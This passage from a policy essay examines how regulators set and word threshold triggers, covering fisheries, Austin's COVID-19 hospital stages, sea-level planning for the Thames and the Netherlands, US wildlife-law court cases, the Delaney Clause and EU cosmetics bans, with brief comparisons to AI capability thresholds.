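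Southern bluefin tuna is a more encouraging case. By 2010 the stock had fallen to 5 per cent of its historical level, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025). The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) adopted a rule for setting catch limits in 2011, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture. The current aim is a 50 per cent chance that the stock will exceed 30 per cent of its unfished level by 2035. In 2026 CCSBT scientists estimated the stock at 28 per cent, with a plausible range of 21 to 37, and they now expect it to reach the target by 2028. The timing is consistent with the rule having worked, but there is no comparable stock without a rule against which to measure how much of the recovery the rule caused.

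People have also had to revise the tuna rule and check that it still fits the stock and the data. Its first version relied on an aerial survey that measured how many young fish were joining the stock. The survey stopped in 2018, so the commission had to adopt a new rule the following year, according to a CCSBT (2025) working paper. Scientists also check for "exceptional circumstances", in which the stock or the data no longer match the assumptions they used to test the rule. According to another CCSBT (2025) paper, a shortage of tissue samples did not qualify, because the calculation could adjust for it. In 2026 the scientists decided that an unusually high catch rate did qualify. The commission noted their advice and set a limit of 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029, according to the CCSBT.

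In December 2025 the fisheries commission for the western and central Pacific agreed on a similar procedure for South Pacific albacore tuna (RNZ, *Management plan for albacore tuna agreed at Fisheries Commission*, 2025).

### Austin's hospital thresholds

In the spring of 2020, officials in Austin, Texas, had to decide when to impose and lift restrictions against COVID-19. Researchers helped them find thresholds by optimisation, using a computer to search for the values that best met a stated goal. Duque and colleagues tried this with two levels of restriction in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (2020). *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes the four-stage system that Austin introduced in May 2020.

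The indicator was the number of new COVID-19 patients admitted to hospital each day, averaged over a week. Case counts rose and fell with the amount of testing, and deaths came weeks after infection. Admissions gave the clearest early sign of what hospitals would soon face. The stages ran from blue, which involved little more than advice on masks and distancing, through yellow and orange to red, which meant a stay-at-home order.

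The city wanted to keep its intensive care units from overflowing while spending as little time as possible under costly restrictions. The researchers required a probability of at least 95 per cent that patients would not outnumber the 331 available intensive care beds. Within that limit, they minimised the total cost of restrictions. They assumed that each day in a stage cost ten times as much as a day in the stage below, so a red day counted as much as ten orange days or a thousand blue ones. This approach meant they did not have to estimate the cost of an overwhelmed hospital, but the 95 per cent requirement was still a judgement about how much risk to accept.

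The computer ran 300 simulations of the epidemic, each covering a year from October 2020. The best thresholds were 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. The wide gap between orange and red makes sense given the assumed costs, because moving to orange early is a cheap way to avoid red. To prevent constant switching, the city had to stay in each stage for at least two weeks.

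Yang and colleagues then compared these thresholds with four alternatives in 300 fresh simulations:

| Rule | Median days in red | Chance of too few intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's four stages | 14 | 2.7% |
| Only yellow and red | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, protecting total hospital beds | 0 | 20% |
| French rule, based on share of intensive care beds occupied | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard proposal, based on new cases | 42 | 0% |

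The two-stage rule and the Harvard proposal were slightly safer than Austin's rule but required several more weeks of lockdown. The French rule was less safe than Austin's and also required more lockdown. It relied on bed occupancy, which rises after admissions do, so by the time it triggered the red stage the city needed a long lockdown that often still came too late. Moving a threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas an earlier indicator can reduce both. The comparison favours Austin's rule, because Yang and colleagues tested every rule in the same model of Austin that they had used to set their own thresholds.

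That October, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. This reduced H in the first formula by 40 per cent. Duque and colleagues had cautioned that their pilot did not account for the effect of the coming influenza season on capacity. Yang and colleagues reran the optimisation and got lower thresholds for orange and red. The city feared that announcing the change immediately would undermine public trust, so it waited until admissions began to rise, when there was still time to win support.

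Austin moved to red on 23 December 2020 under the revised thresholds. The number of patients in intensive care peaked on 12 January, just below 200. The margin was so narrow that the original thresholds would probably have triggered red too late. By 22 March 2021, the county around Austin had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole and 120 in the county around Houston. However, the counties differ in other ways besides their alert systems, and some of the people who reported these results had designed or run Austin's system. The number of patients in intensive care is better evidence that the thresholds worked, because the researchers designed them to keep patients within capacity.

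Yang and colleagues also assumed in their model that people would obey each stage about as well as they had earlier in the year. They warn that if compliance had slipped, the thresholds might not have protected the hospitals. They checked their assumptions every week and found that the thresholds needed to change only once, after the loss of beds.

### How long it takes to see the sea accelerate

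A rise in hospital admissions shows up within days, but a clear signal in sea level data can take decades to emerge. Building a flood barrier can also take decades.

Planners deal with this through *adaptation pathways*, which are alternative sequences of measures for different rates of sea level rise. Each measure works up to a certain point, after which another is needed. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) counts back from that point by the time needed to prepare and build the next measure. This gives the latest moment when planners can decide on that measure without leaving a gap in protection.

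London's plan for the Thames estuary, first published in 2012, ties the raising of river walls to how often the Thames Barrier closes. The barrier closes when a high tide threatens to spill over the walls upstream. As the sea rises it will have to close more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and makes it less reliable. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, gives the limit as an average of 50 closures a year. The walls upstream must be higher before closures reach that level, so that the barrier can stay open on more tides.

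The number of closures would be a poor trigger on its own. It exceeded ten in only three years between 1982 and 2020, but one of those years had 50. Closures showed no statistically significant increase over the period, even though the sea at the mouth of the estuary had risen by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, compared with an average of 1.4 since 1911. The Environment Agency therefore uses projections of high tides to estimate when closures will reach the limit, and sets a deadline for raising the walls. It can move the deadline at each review, but the planned height of the walls stays the same.

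The first full revision brought several deadlines forward. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the walls upstream must be ready by 2050 instead of 2065. The barrier's replacement or upgrade must be in operation by 2070, as before, but the decision is now due by 2040 instead of 2050, to leave enough time for planning and approval. The original plan had also underestimated the planning time for defences downstream, which the agency now puts at ten to fifteen years instead of five.

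Acting early costs money. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates the cost from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, about 50% more than the 2012 estimate. Some people still consider the timetable too slow. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* quotes a critic who worries that another year with 50 closures could easily happen, and reports the agency's reply that it might choose the new barrier before 2040.

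The Dutch Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands from floods and water shortages, has a group of experts who watch for signs that its plans need to change. Haasnoot and colleagues describe how the group chose what to monitor. Flood damage would convince politicians, but damaging floods are too rare to reveal a trend in time. Global sea level gives an earlier signal than the level on the Dutch coast, where local variation hides the trend. For rivers, the average summer flow reveals a change sooner than the extreme flows that cause floods.

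To see how long detection might take, researchers generated many artificial weather records for a world that warms by 4°C by 2100. In half of them, a trend toward drier summers became statistically significant between about 2025 and 2035. A change in summer river flow took roughly ten years longer to detect. A trend counted as significant if one of that size would appear less than 5 per cent of the time in an unchanging climate.

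Haasnoot and colleagues suggest matching the strength of the evidence to the cost of the response. A weak signal, which has up to a 25 per cent probability of arising by chance, can justify more research or preparation. Large investments call for a strong signal, for which that probability is 5 per cent or less. This agrees with the cost formula, which allows cheap measures at lower probabilities of harm. But if a flood defence takes 20 to 30 years to build, a government may have to act on a weak signal, and sometimes before any signal appears. A significance test controls only false alarms, so a government that always waits for 5 per cent may be accepting a high risk of missing a real change.

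As of 2018, the Delta Programme had not set numerical thresholds for its indicators and treated the detection of a trend as the signal. Its *Adaptive delta management* describes how, when the programme's experts warned that sea level rise might be accelerating, the government started a research programme in 2019. No construction had been tied to the signal in advance.

Haigh, Wahl and colleagues (2014), in *Timescales for detecting a significant acceleration in sea level rise*, examined how many years of data would be enough to detect faster rise. They extended ten tide gauge records and two averages to 2100, assuming a total rise of between half a metre and two metres. They then added realistic random variation 10,000 times and looked for the date at which the faster rise became unmistakable.

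Single gauges with less than about 130 years of data rarely showed a significant acceleration in sea-level rise. Comparing periods of 30 to 40 years revealed unprecedented rates of rise earliest. With ten-year periods and a rise of half a metre, an unprecedented rate would probably not be detectable until after 2100. Relying on a single gauge instead of the global average could delay detection by up to 60 years. Haigh and colleagues found that the best way to detect an acceleration sooner was to identify natural variations and remove them from the data.

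Keizer, Le Bars and colleagues (2023), in *The acceleration of sea-level rise along the coast of the Netherlands*, did this for six Dutch gauges with records since 1890. After removing the effects of wind and of an 18.6-year tidal cycle, they found that the sea rose by about 1.5 millimetres a year between 1940 and 1959 and by 2.9 between 2000 and 2019, and that the acceleration began in the 1960s. Many earlier studies of the North Sea had found no significant acceleration. If a Dutch rule had required proof of acceleration from local gauges, its lead time would have included up to half a century of detection before construction began.

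Today's rate of sea level rise, even if measured correctly, may not be the right one for planning. At 2.9 millimetres a year, the sea rises about 9 centimetres during a 30-year lead time, so a planner would set the threshold 9 centimetres below the danger level. The Environment Agency uses the highest of the official British projections, which averages about 10 millimetres a year from 1990 to 2100. At that rate, the threshold has to be about 31 centimetres below the danger level.

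### When the harm has never happened

Fishery scientists, Austin's researchers and flood planners all had records from which to estimate H and g. Austin could count its beds, and it had almost eight months of hospital data showing how fast the disease spread under different restrictions. The Thames and Dutch planners had more than a century of tide measurements. Their figures still needed large corrections. The formulas remain valid for a danger that has never occurred, such as a new technology's first catastrophe, but there may be no data to put into them.

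An error in H changes the threshold in proportion. If mussels clog the pipe at 50 per square metre instead of 100, the threshold should be half as high. An error in the growth rate does more damage because it compounds over the lead time. Suppose the mussels double every four months, not every six as the town believed. With a twelve-month lead time, the right threshold is 12.5. If the town waits for 25, its pipe will clog four months before the screens are ready. With screens already in store and a lead time of six months, the right threshold is about 35. If the town waits for 50, the pipe will clog only two months too soon. Preparing in advance therefore partly protects the town from errors in its estimate of the growth rate.

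The growth rate may also be unsteady. If an indicator jumps, it may pass both the threshold and the danger level, H, between one measurement and the next. The abilities of AI models can jump in this way when one generation follows another within months. Drafters then have to set the threshold at least one plausible jump below H, or require more frequent measurements.

The costs are harder still to estimate, because they depend on values as well as facts. If a miss would cost 199 times as much as a false alarm instead of 19 times, the town should act at a probability of 0.5 per cent instead of 5. People who try to value an unprecedented disaster can easily differ by that much, and they have no past cases from which to calculate its probability. The formula can't settle such a dispute, but people can use it to work out what each position implies. Someone who accepts that the risk is 1 per cent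 and still opposes acting must believe that a miss would cost less than 99 times as much as a false alarm, or that the measure would not work.

Drafters without data can still look for a threshold that performs tolerably across a wide range of assumed danger levels and growth rates, as the fishery scientists do. They can also follow the Dutch practice of responding to weak evidence with research and preparation, which cost little if the alarm is false and shorten the lead time if it is real.

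## Wording the trigger so that it binds

A threshold protects nobody if officials can satisfy the rule by doing nothing. Suppose the seaside town promised only to "monitor water quality and take appropriate action if conditions deteriorate". A council that tested the water once a summer and discussed the result would arguably have kept that promise. A binding rule is longer:

- The health officer samples the water at the pier every morning from May to September.
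- If a sample contains 500 or more faecal bacteria per 100 millilitres, the officer closes the beach within an hour of receiving the result.
- The beach stays closed until two samples in a row are below 500.
- If the officer misses a sample, the beach closes until the next clean one.

A court can tell whether the town has broken this rule because the wording specifies the quantity, the method of measurement, the deadline, the protective measure and the person who must act. It also specifies what happens when data are missing.

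A rule that responds to a change, such as a 15 per cent decline in a deer herd, needs a baseline. If a herd of 1,000 shrinks to 700 before the baseline year, the rule takes effect at 595 animals instead of 850. The rule must also define the herd. If officials count those 1,000 deer as part of a wider population of 5,000, the loss of half of them will be recorded as a decline of only 10 per cent.

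American courts have often tested such wording in disputes over wildlife and public land. The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies from jeopardizing the survival of a listed species. An agency whose project may harm one must consult a federal wildlife agency, usually the Fish and Wildlife Service, which states its conclusion in a *biological opinion*. Where the science is uncertain, the opinion may rely on a promise to monitor the species and add protections if it declines. Opponents can then ask a judge whether the promise is firm enough to rely on.

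### Six plans with triggers

In *Decision-making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, Schultz and Nie (2012) examined six cases in which agencies had used triggers. Some of the weak points in the table are allegations by opponents of the plans.

| Plan | Trigger | Response | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia River dams | Four-year average of wild adult salmon falls to a level with less than a 10 per cent likelihood, judging by past data | Options for dams, predators, fishing and hatcheries | The plan did not require any particular option |
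| Pinedale Anticline gas field, Wyoming | Mule deer decline by 15 per cent | The Bureau of Land Management chooses from a list that includes habitat work and lease buyouts | Gas companies helped design the scheme |
| Plum Creek Timber's fish plan | Streams warm by 1°C after logging | The company revises its rules for streamside land | The warming must be statistically significant |
| State wolf plans (Montana's trigger shown) | Fewer than 15 breeding pairs | No hunting or trapping | No guaranteed funding |
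| Elk in Rocky Mountain National Park | Aspen and willow show no improvement at a five-yearly check | More fencing, moving elk, fertility control | No clear deadline for the response |
| Northwest Forest Plan | Surveyors find certain rare species before logging | Protection of the site | No trigger based on the number of spotted owls |

Schultz and Nie call most of these plans contingency planning, or "adaptive mitigation", because the plans lack the experiments that define adaptive management. An agency would promise to respond if deer or salmon declined, but its monitoring was not designed to show why they had declined. The agency might then plant shrubs for deer that were avoiding traffic. The elk plan comes closest to an experiment because it compares fenced and unfenced vegetation.

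A trigger rule can bind an agency even if the agency learns nothing from applying it. The lack of learning matters less for enforcing the rule than for revising it, because an agency that doesn't know why it reached a threshold has little basis for improving the rule. Schultz and Nie add that giving a rule the wrong label can reduce trust in the agency, because people who expected an experiment feel misled.

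### What limited enforcement

A Bureau of Land Management plan for Utah stated that the use of off-road vehicles "will be monitored and closed if warranted". In 2004 the Supreme Court held that nobody could enforce this sentence, because a land-use plan is generally a statement of priorities and a broad intention to monitor is not a specific action that a judge can order. The Court left open the possibility that an agency could bind itself with clearer language.

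Agencies have lost in court when monitoring was a condition of something they wanted to do. In one case, the Bureau had approved grazing leases without first doing the monitoring its own plan required. The Northwest Forest Plan likewise required surveys for some species before loggers could disturb the ground. A judge would hesitate to run a monitoring programme but can easily stop a timber sale that lacks the required survey. Conditions in a permit are also easier to enforce than statements in a plan, which is why Plum Creek's commitments had some force.

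Even an enforceable duty to monitor may produce little useful information. Schultz and Nie found that courts are unlikely to judge the quality of monitoring as long as some takes place. Monitoring can also be expensive, and it is often the first thing agencies cut. Under the Northwest Forest Plan it cost more than $50 million in ten years. Schultz and Nie cite a study of conservation plans for private land in which 98 per cent of the plans named a source of funds for protective measures, but only 77 per cent had significant money set aside at the start.

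When monitoring lapses, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under grazing rules the Bureau issued in 2006, it could not correct a rancher's practices until monitoring data showed a change was needed. The Bureau lacked the staff and money for even minimal monitoring, so ranchers could continue without correction. The town's rule instead closes the beach when monitoring lapses.

Some prescribed responses added no new obligation. Plum Creek promised to fence every badly damaged stretch of stream by the ninth year. If it had fenced less than half by the sixth year, it had to speed up and finish by the ninth, as it had already promised.

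### How agencies fared in court

The legal scholars J. B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman read 31 federal decisions on adaptive management for a 2010 article and, according to Schultz and Nie, found that agencies had lost more than half. Agencies often lost because they wanted to keep their options open but also had to show that they would meet a legal standard. Ruhl and Fischman later extended their reading to 53 decisions. The plans' main defects were unclear objectives, missing monitoring thresholds, and no definition of what the agency would do when a threshold was reached. People sue over the plans they distrust most, so these decisions can't show how common such defects are among all plans.

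#### Smelt and the pumps

The delta smelt is a small fish that lives only in the delta inland from San Francisco Bay, where two large projects divert water. An autumn index of its abundance fell from 863 in 1999 to 74 in 2004, the lowest on record. In 2005 the Fish and Wildlife Service still concluded that the projects would not jeopardize the smelt, although the plans would raise the maximum daily diversion at one site by 27 per cent. The Service conceded that existing protections might be inadequate and relied partly on an "adaptive management" process.

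That process had triggers, including the previous year's fish count and the estimated length of the spawning season, but no level of decline in the smelt required anyone to reduce pumping. When a trigger was met, a working group could decide whether to meet, and then whether to recommend anything to a separate team of managers, who did not have to act on the advice.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne*, Judge Oliver Wanger (2007) rejected the biological opinion for the delta smelt. He applied an earlier court's test that protective measures must be specific, certain to occur, and subject to deadlines or other enforceable obligations. The opinion's measures failed that test, but the water agencies had already used the opinion to justify firm commitments. According to Earthjustice's *Federal Judge Throws Out Biological Opinion for Threatened Delta Smelt*, a statement by the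 plaintiffs' lawyers, these included renewed water contracts lasting 25 and 40 years.

A year later, Wanger accepted the corresponding measures for salmon in the same river system. They included a temperature limit of 56 degrees Fahrenheit (about 13°C) for part of the river. If the operators could not meet it, they had to look for other ways to comply and reopen consultation before deciding on the year's water deliveries. The limit was part of a legally binding statement, and a breach delayed decisions the operators wanted to make.

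#### Grizzlies and their food

The Fish and Wildlife Service removed Yellowstone's grizzly bears from the list of threatened species in 2007, relying on a conservation strategy that aimed to keep more than 500 bears. In 2009 Judge Donald Molloy restored their protection, partly because the strategy depended on "promises, or good intentions for future action". The state plans did not require any particular response if monitoring showed that bear deaths exceeded the limits. Outside the bears' core habitat, the Forest Service had adopted discretionary guidelines instead of binding standards.

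The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed with Molloy on this point in 2011 and found the existing protections adequate. It still kept the bears on the list because the Service had not adequately explained why the ongoing loss of whitebark pines, whose seeds the bears eat, would not threaten the population. A general promise to monitor and adapt was not enough, because the Service had not tied a specific response to the loss of the pines.

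The two courts therefore disagreed about how much of a conservation plan has to be binding. The appeal ruling is the better guide to the law. It allows an agency to leave some details open, but the agency can't rely on future adaptation instead of explaining a danger it already knows about.

#### Two lynx and two lynx

Molloy also decided *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Fish & Wildlife Service* (2018) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana. The disputed trigger in that case did contain numbers. The Service runs a tagging programme for the export of bobcat pelts, and traps set for bobcats sometimes catch Canada lynx, a threatened species in most of the United States. Under the Service's rule, "two (2) lynx may be killed and two (2) injured annually" over a ten-year term. If trapping exceeded that limit, the Service would have to reopen its assessment of the programme.

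The plaintiffs argued that three of the words left the limit unclear:

- *And* could mean that trappers exceeded the limit only if they both killed and injured too many lynx. Twelve injuries without a death might then not count.
- *Annually*, read together with the ten-year term, could mean that the excess had to recur year after year.
- *Injured* had no definition. It could include pain and stress, or only visible wounds, and some serious injuries take days to appear.

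A Service official had testified that three deaths or three injuries in one year would each exceed the limit. In January 2018 a federal judge in Idaho accepted that reading. Nine months later Molloy agreed that the reading was reasonable, but he did not accept it as a fix for a sentence that the Service could simply have rewritten. He considered the problem with "annually" too slight to invalidate the rule by itself.

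The word "injured" was a more serious defect, because a lynx released unharmed did not count toward the limit. That judgment usually fell to the trapper, who had no training in diagnosing injuries and might have reason not to report one. When asked for a definition, the official said she would use the dictionary. Maine, by contrast, had proposed that veterinarians help develop a system for rating injuries and train the staff who evaluate them. AI developers describe most of their capability thresholds in words, and they face a similar problem when experts can read those words differently.

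The reporting rules did not match the limit either. They called for reports of every trapped lynx, whereas only dead or injured animals counted toward the limit. The Service knew of just eight captures between 2001 and 2012, and in 2007 the same official wrote that the states were not reporting as they should. The Service's finding that trappers had never reached the limit was therefore weak evidence that lynx were safe.

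Molloy agreed with the plaintiffs about the wording and ordered the Service to rewrite the rule, but left the old rule in force until it did, so the limit did not change immediately.

### Numbers in two steps

A single threshold tempts managers to operate just short of it, so it is better to set several triggers. *Decision Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2011), an earlier version of their study, compares these to traffic lights. A yellow trigger calls for more protection or slower development while there is still time, and a red one marks a legal limit that nobody may cross. A green trigger permits more activity when conditions are good.

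The Columbia River plan had two triggers. The first, an early warning, applied when the four-year average number of wild adult salmon fell to a level that had less than a 20 per cent chance of occurring, based on historical data. The second, set at 10 per cent, activated the "rapid response" options. Oregon objected that salmon would be in serious danger before their numbers fell to either level, and that the triggers would then produce mainly plans and studies.

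In 2011 a federal judge rejected the biological opinion that contained this plan. The plan's triggers were precise, but the judge found that the government had not identified specific, verifiable measures beyond 2013. He distinguished adjusting a list of known actions from promising "to figure it all out in the future".

Federal plans adopted in 2015 for the greater sage-grouse, a ground-nesting bird of the American West, set two triggers for action. Managers were to investigate the cause and adjust individual projects at the "soft" trigger, and apply stricter land-use rules, written beforehand, at the "hard" trigger. In Idaho, the soft and hard triggers were losses of 10 and 20 per cent, compared with 2011, in either habitat or the number of males counted at breeding grounds. The bird-count triggers also depended on whether the population was still shrinking, which made one bad season less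 likely to set off the stricter rules. When an area reached its hard trigger, managers had to extend the protections for the best habitat to the next-best habitat there.

A trigger can set a clear number and still leave open how the change is measured, as happened at the Pinedale gas field. The plan's trigger for mule deer was a 15 per cent decline, in one year or over several, compared with a reference area. The three largest gas companies provided $36 million for monitoring and protective measures. The Bureau of Land Management chose 2006 as the baseline, six years after drilling had intensified, and conservation groups said this hid earlier losses.

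By 2010 research showed that the herd was less than half its estimated 2001 size, enough to activate the trigger even with the later baseline. The Bureau then had to choose a response from a list that ranged from improving habitat to buying out leases, so it could comply without slowing the drilling. A conservation group had argued in court that the companies would change their operations only if they agreed to, and only after every other option had failed. The court upheld the plan in 2010 because the law at issue required the Bureau to discuss protective measures adequately, not to guarantee that they would work. As of 2012, Schultz and Nie could not yet say how the Bureau would respond to the loss of deer.

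### The case for leaving room

Agencies reply that precise triggers invite lawsuits and fix poor science in law. In the smelt case, government lawyers argued that scientists knew too little about the fish to measure the effects of pumping with certainty. An agency that has to set a number under those conditions may choose a bad one, which its opponents can then cite against it.

The National Park Service limited snowmobiles in Yellowstone to 720 a day and set thresholds for noise and air pollution. When monitoring showed levels above several of these thresholds, environmental groups cited the results as proof of unacceptable harm. The Park Service answered that the thresholds were only early warnings, but it lost in 2008 because it had never explained what level of harm *would* be unacceptable. Setting a separate limit for unacceptable harm, or at least explaining where that limit lay and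 why, would have supported its defence.

Precise triggers can also have drawbacks their drafters did not expect. When surveyors under the Northwest Forest Plan found a protected species, the agency usually dropped the proposed timber sale. This was part of the reason timber production fell well short of forecasts. Successive governments spent years trying to change the survey rules and defending the changes in court.

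Agencies were also sued over vague wording. After Wanger rejected the first smelt plan, which relied on an open-ended process, the Fish and Wildlife Service issued a new one in 2008 with numerical limits on water flows. The new plan also limited how far inland slightly salty water could reach in autumn, to a monthly average of 74 kilometres from the Golden Gate Bridge in wet years and 81 kilometres in moderately wet ones. Water users challenged those limits too, in a case before Wanger (2011), but the limits survived, and in 2014 the Ninth Circuit upheld the plan's scientific conclusions.

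The concern that a fixed trigger can lock in outdated science has more support. The wolf plans rested on a federal recovery goal from 1987, which called for 30 breeding pairs and 300 wolves across three areas. By 2009 critics were citing research indicating that a healthy population would need 2,000 to 5,000 wolves. Montana's threshold of 15 pairs was easy to enforce, but it could have been far too low.

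Formal plans can also obstruct new evidence. In the Pacific Northwest, the government expected to need about five years of data before reconsidering protection for the red tree vole, a small rodent that spotted owls eat. The Bureau of Land Management reduced the vole's protection after the first annual review and removed it the following year. A court held in 2006 that the Bureau should first have amended its plan and carried out a new environmental analysis. About 80 per cent of the Bureau's data were new, so the ruling slowed its response to evidence, but it also stopped the Bureau from abandoning its own standard of proof without amending the plan.

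Courts have allowed quicker changes when an agency studied a range of options at the outset. In 2008 they let the Army Corps of Engineers alter its spring water releases on the Missouri River without a full new study, because an earlier one had covered effects of that kind. The elk plan's managers updated their thresholds in 2011 after collecting better baseline data. They kept their long-term goals but set new starting points from which they expected improvement, such as regrowth in 13 per cent of aspen stands. An agency unsure where to set a threshold can likewise publish a provisional one, with a review date and the range within which it may move, while the current value stays binding.

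## Linking the finding to a measure

Suppose a health officer signs a finding that the sea at a beach has reached 500 bacteria per 100 millilitres. The rule can link that finding to the closing of the beach in three ways. Under an *automatic* link, the signed finding closes the beach, and nobody may decide otherwise. Under a *presumptive* link, the beach closes unless someone, such as a hotel owner with a second laboratory report, proves that an exception applies. Under a *discretionary* link, the officer may close the beach but does not have to.

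Whether the link is automatic, presumptive or discretionary determines who has to act after the finding. Opponents have to change the law if the measure is automatic, and persuade the regulator if it is presumptive. If it is discretionary, the regulator has to justify the measure over their objections. The three types of link have long records in US food additives, EU cosmetics and new US medicines, respectively.

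### Food additives and the Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to show that food additives were safe, and James Delaney, a congressman from New York, secured a further clause. According to DLA Piper's *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3 under the Delaney Clause* (2025), it prohibits any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, even if the risk to people is low or absent. Congress extended the clause to colours in 1960, according to Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025).

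The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses scientific judgement only to make the finding, when it decides whether the tests were appropriate and whether the additive caused the tumours. Once it has made that finding, it may not consider the dose, the benefits or the differences between rats and people. This was a reasonable rule for 1958, when scientists could not say at what dose, if any, a carcinogen became harmless. It also spared officials from arguing with manufacturers over how much cancer was acceptable.

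The clause contained no number, however, so its reach depended on what scientists could detect. Under the law, an additive is almost anything that can be expected to get into food, including traces from packaging. In the 1950s chemists typically measured such traces in parts per million. Within a few decades they could measure parts per billion, which in effect lowered the threshold, and a plastic bottle that had seemed to release nothing turned out to release a carcinogen. Toxicologists were also testing more chemicals, often at the highest doses animals could tolerate, and finding more that caused tumours.

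Courts and officials responded by narrowing what counted as an additive. In *Monsanto v. Kennedy* (1979), a case about plastic drinks bottles, a federal appeals court held that the FDA could disregard substances that migrate from packaging in amounts too small to matter for health. In 1982 the FDA also stopped treating a carcinogenic impurity as proof that the whole additive was a carcinogen.

#### Saccharin

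No such interpretation was available for saccharin, because manufacturers added it to food on purpose. In 1977, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats that had eaten large amounts of it, the FDA proposed a ban. The government had banned cyclamate, the main rival sweetener, under the same clause in 1969, so a saccharin ban would have left dieters and people with diabetes without a low-calorie sweetener. Many of them protested, and later that year Congress passed the Saccharin Study and Labeling Act, which blocked the ban for eighteen months and required a warning label instead. Congress renewed the moratorium repeatedly.

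Later research indicated that the tumours arose through a process peculiar to rats. In 2000 the government's toxicology programme removed saccharin from its list of likely human carcinogens, and Congress dropped the label. The alarm had probably been false, but nobody knew this in 1977, when Congress suspended the ban because people wanted the product. It might have done the same for a sweetener that did cause cancer in people.

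#### Trivial risks and pesticides

The FDA tried to create an exception for risks too small to matter. It wanted to approve two cosmetic dyes that had caused tumours in animals, and estimated the lifetime cancer risk from one of them at no more than one in 19 billion. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court rejected the exception, holding that Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid".

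The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the same argument about pesticides. Residues in processed food could count as additives, and in 1988 the agency found that four pesticides (benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin) caused cancer. It left their permissions in place because it considered the risk negligible. Another appeals court ruled in 1992 that this violated the clause, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992). The four pesticides were widely used. A California official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that farmers applied benomyl to about 40 of the state's processed crops.

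The Supreme Court let the ruling stand. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices" reports that EPA officials estimated at least 32 pesticides might have to be withdrawn, including some with a cancer risk of only one in a million. That risk is trivial for one person, but if all of the roughly 250 million Americans alive at the time had faced it, it would have caused about 250 cancers over their lifetimes, so the EPA's critics had a point.

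William Reilly, a former head of the EPA, objected more convincingly that farmers deprived of a low-risk pesticide might switch to one that did more harm in other ways, and that the clause gave the agency no means of preventing this. The clause also produced odd results because it covered processed food but not raw crops. A farmer could legally spray tomatoes to be sold fresh with a pesticide that was illegal on tomatoes to be canned.

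ACUS's *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* (1993) records that the debate in Washington had turned by then to replacing the zero-risk standard with one of "negligible risk". In 1996 the Food Quality Protection Act removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause. Residues in raw and processed foods must now meet the same standard, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

#### Thirty-seven years of red sweets

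The history of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets and icing, shows that an automatic link can also be very slow. FDA's *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025), the order that finally removed the dye from food, gives the dates. The FDA permanently listed the dye for food and swallowed medicines in 1969, but its listing for cosmetics was provisional and lapsed unless renewed. In February 1990 the FDA concluded that the dye caused thyroid tumours in male rats and declined to renew the provisional listing, which ended the dye's use in cosmetics and in medicines applied to the skin.

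The dye stayed legal in food because a permanent listing continues until the FDA issues an order repealing it, and no deadline required the agency to do so. For cosmetics, the same inaction meant a ban. Consumer groups petitioned the FDA in 2008 and again in 2022. California passed its own ban while the second petition was pending, amid widespread criticism of the FDA's slowness, according to Haynes Boone's *Citing No Risk to Humans, FDA Revokes Authorization of Color Additive* (2025). The FDA issued its order in January 2025. It gave food manufacturers until January 2027 and drug makers until January 2028, so the dye will have remained legal in food for 37 years after the finding.

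By 2025 the FDA no longer believed that the dye endangered anyone. The tumours came from a hormonal effect to which rodents are far more sensitive than people, and they had not appeared in mice, gerbils, dogs or female rats. The highest intake the FDA estimated for people was 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, whereas male rats showed no relevant thyroid effect at 35.8 milligrams, more than 140 times as much. The agency stated that it had to ban the dye even though the dye met its ordinary safety standard. It refused requests to consider alternatives or convene an advisory committee, saying that no question requiring scientific judgement remained.

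### Cosmetics in the European Union

European law also bans ingredients because of what they can do at some dose, but it lets manufacturers argue for an exception. The rule concerns substances that are carcinogenic, mutagenic (able to damage genes) or toxic to reproduction, known together as CMR substances. Premium Beauty News gives the three categories: 1A for known effects, 1B for presumed effects and 2 for suspected ones. A substance passes from classification to ban in four steps:

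1. A national authority or a company proposes a classification, and the European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment publishes an opinion on it.
2. Some months later, the European Commission adds the substance to the EU's list of classified chemicals.
3. Manufacturers who want to keep using it ask for an exemption, and the Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety assesses whether it is safe in cosmetics.
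4. The Commission adds the substance to the list of prohibited cosmetic ingredients, or permits it within limits.

A category 2 substance can be used if it receives a favourable safety opinion. For categories 1A and 1B, the 2009 regulation set four conditions, all of which must be met. The substance must comply with food safety law, have no suitable alternative, serve a particular use with a known exposure, and have passed the committee's safety assessment. An ingredient shown to be safe can therefore still be banned, as happened to zinc pyrithione, an anti-dandruff agent. The committee considered it safe in shampoo at up to 1 per cent, but the Commission was not persuaded that manufacturers lacked alternatives, and the ban took effect in March 2022.

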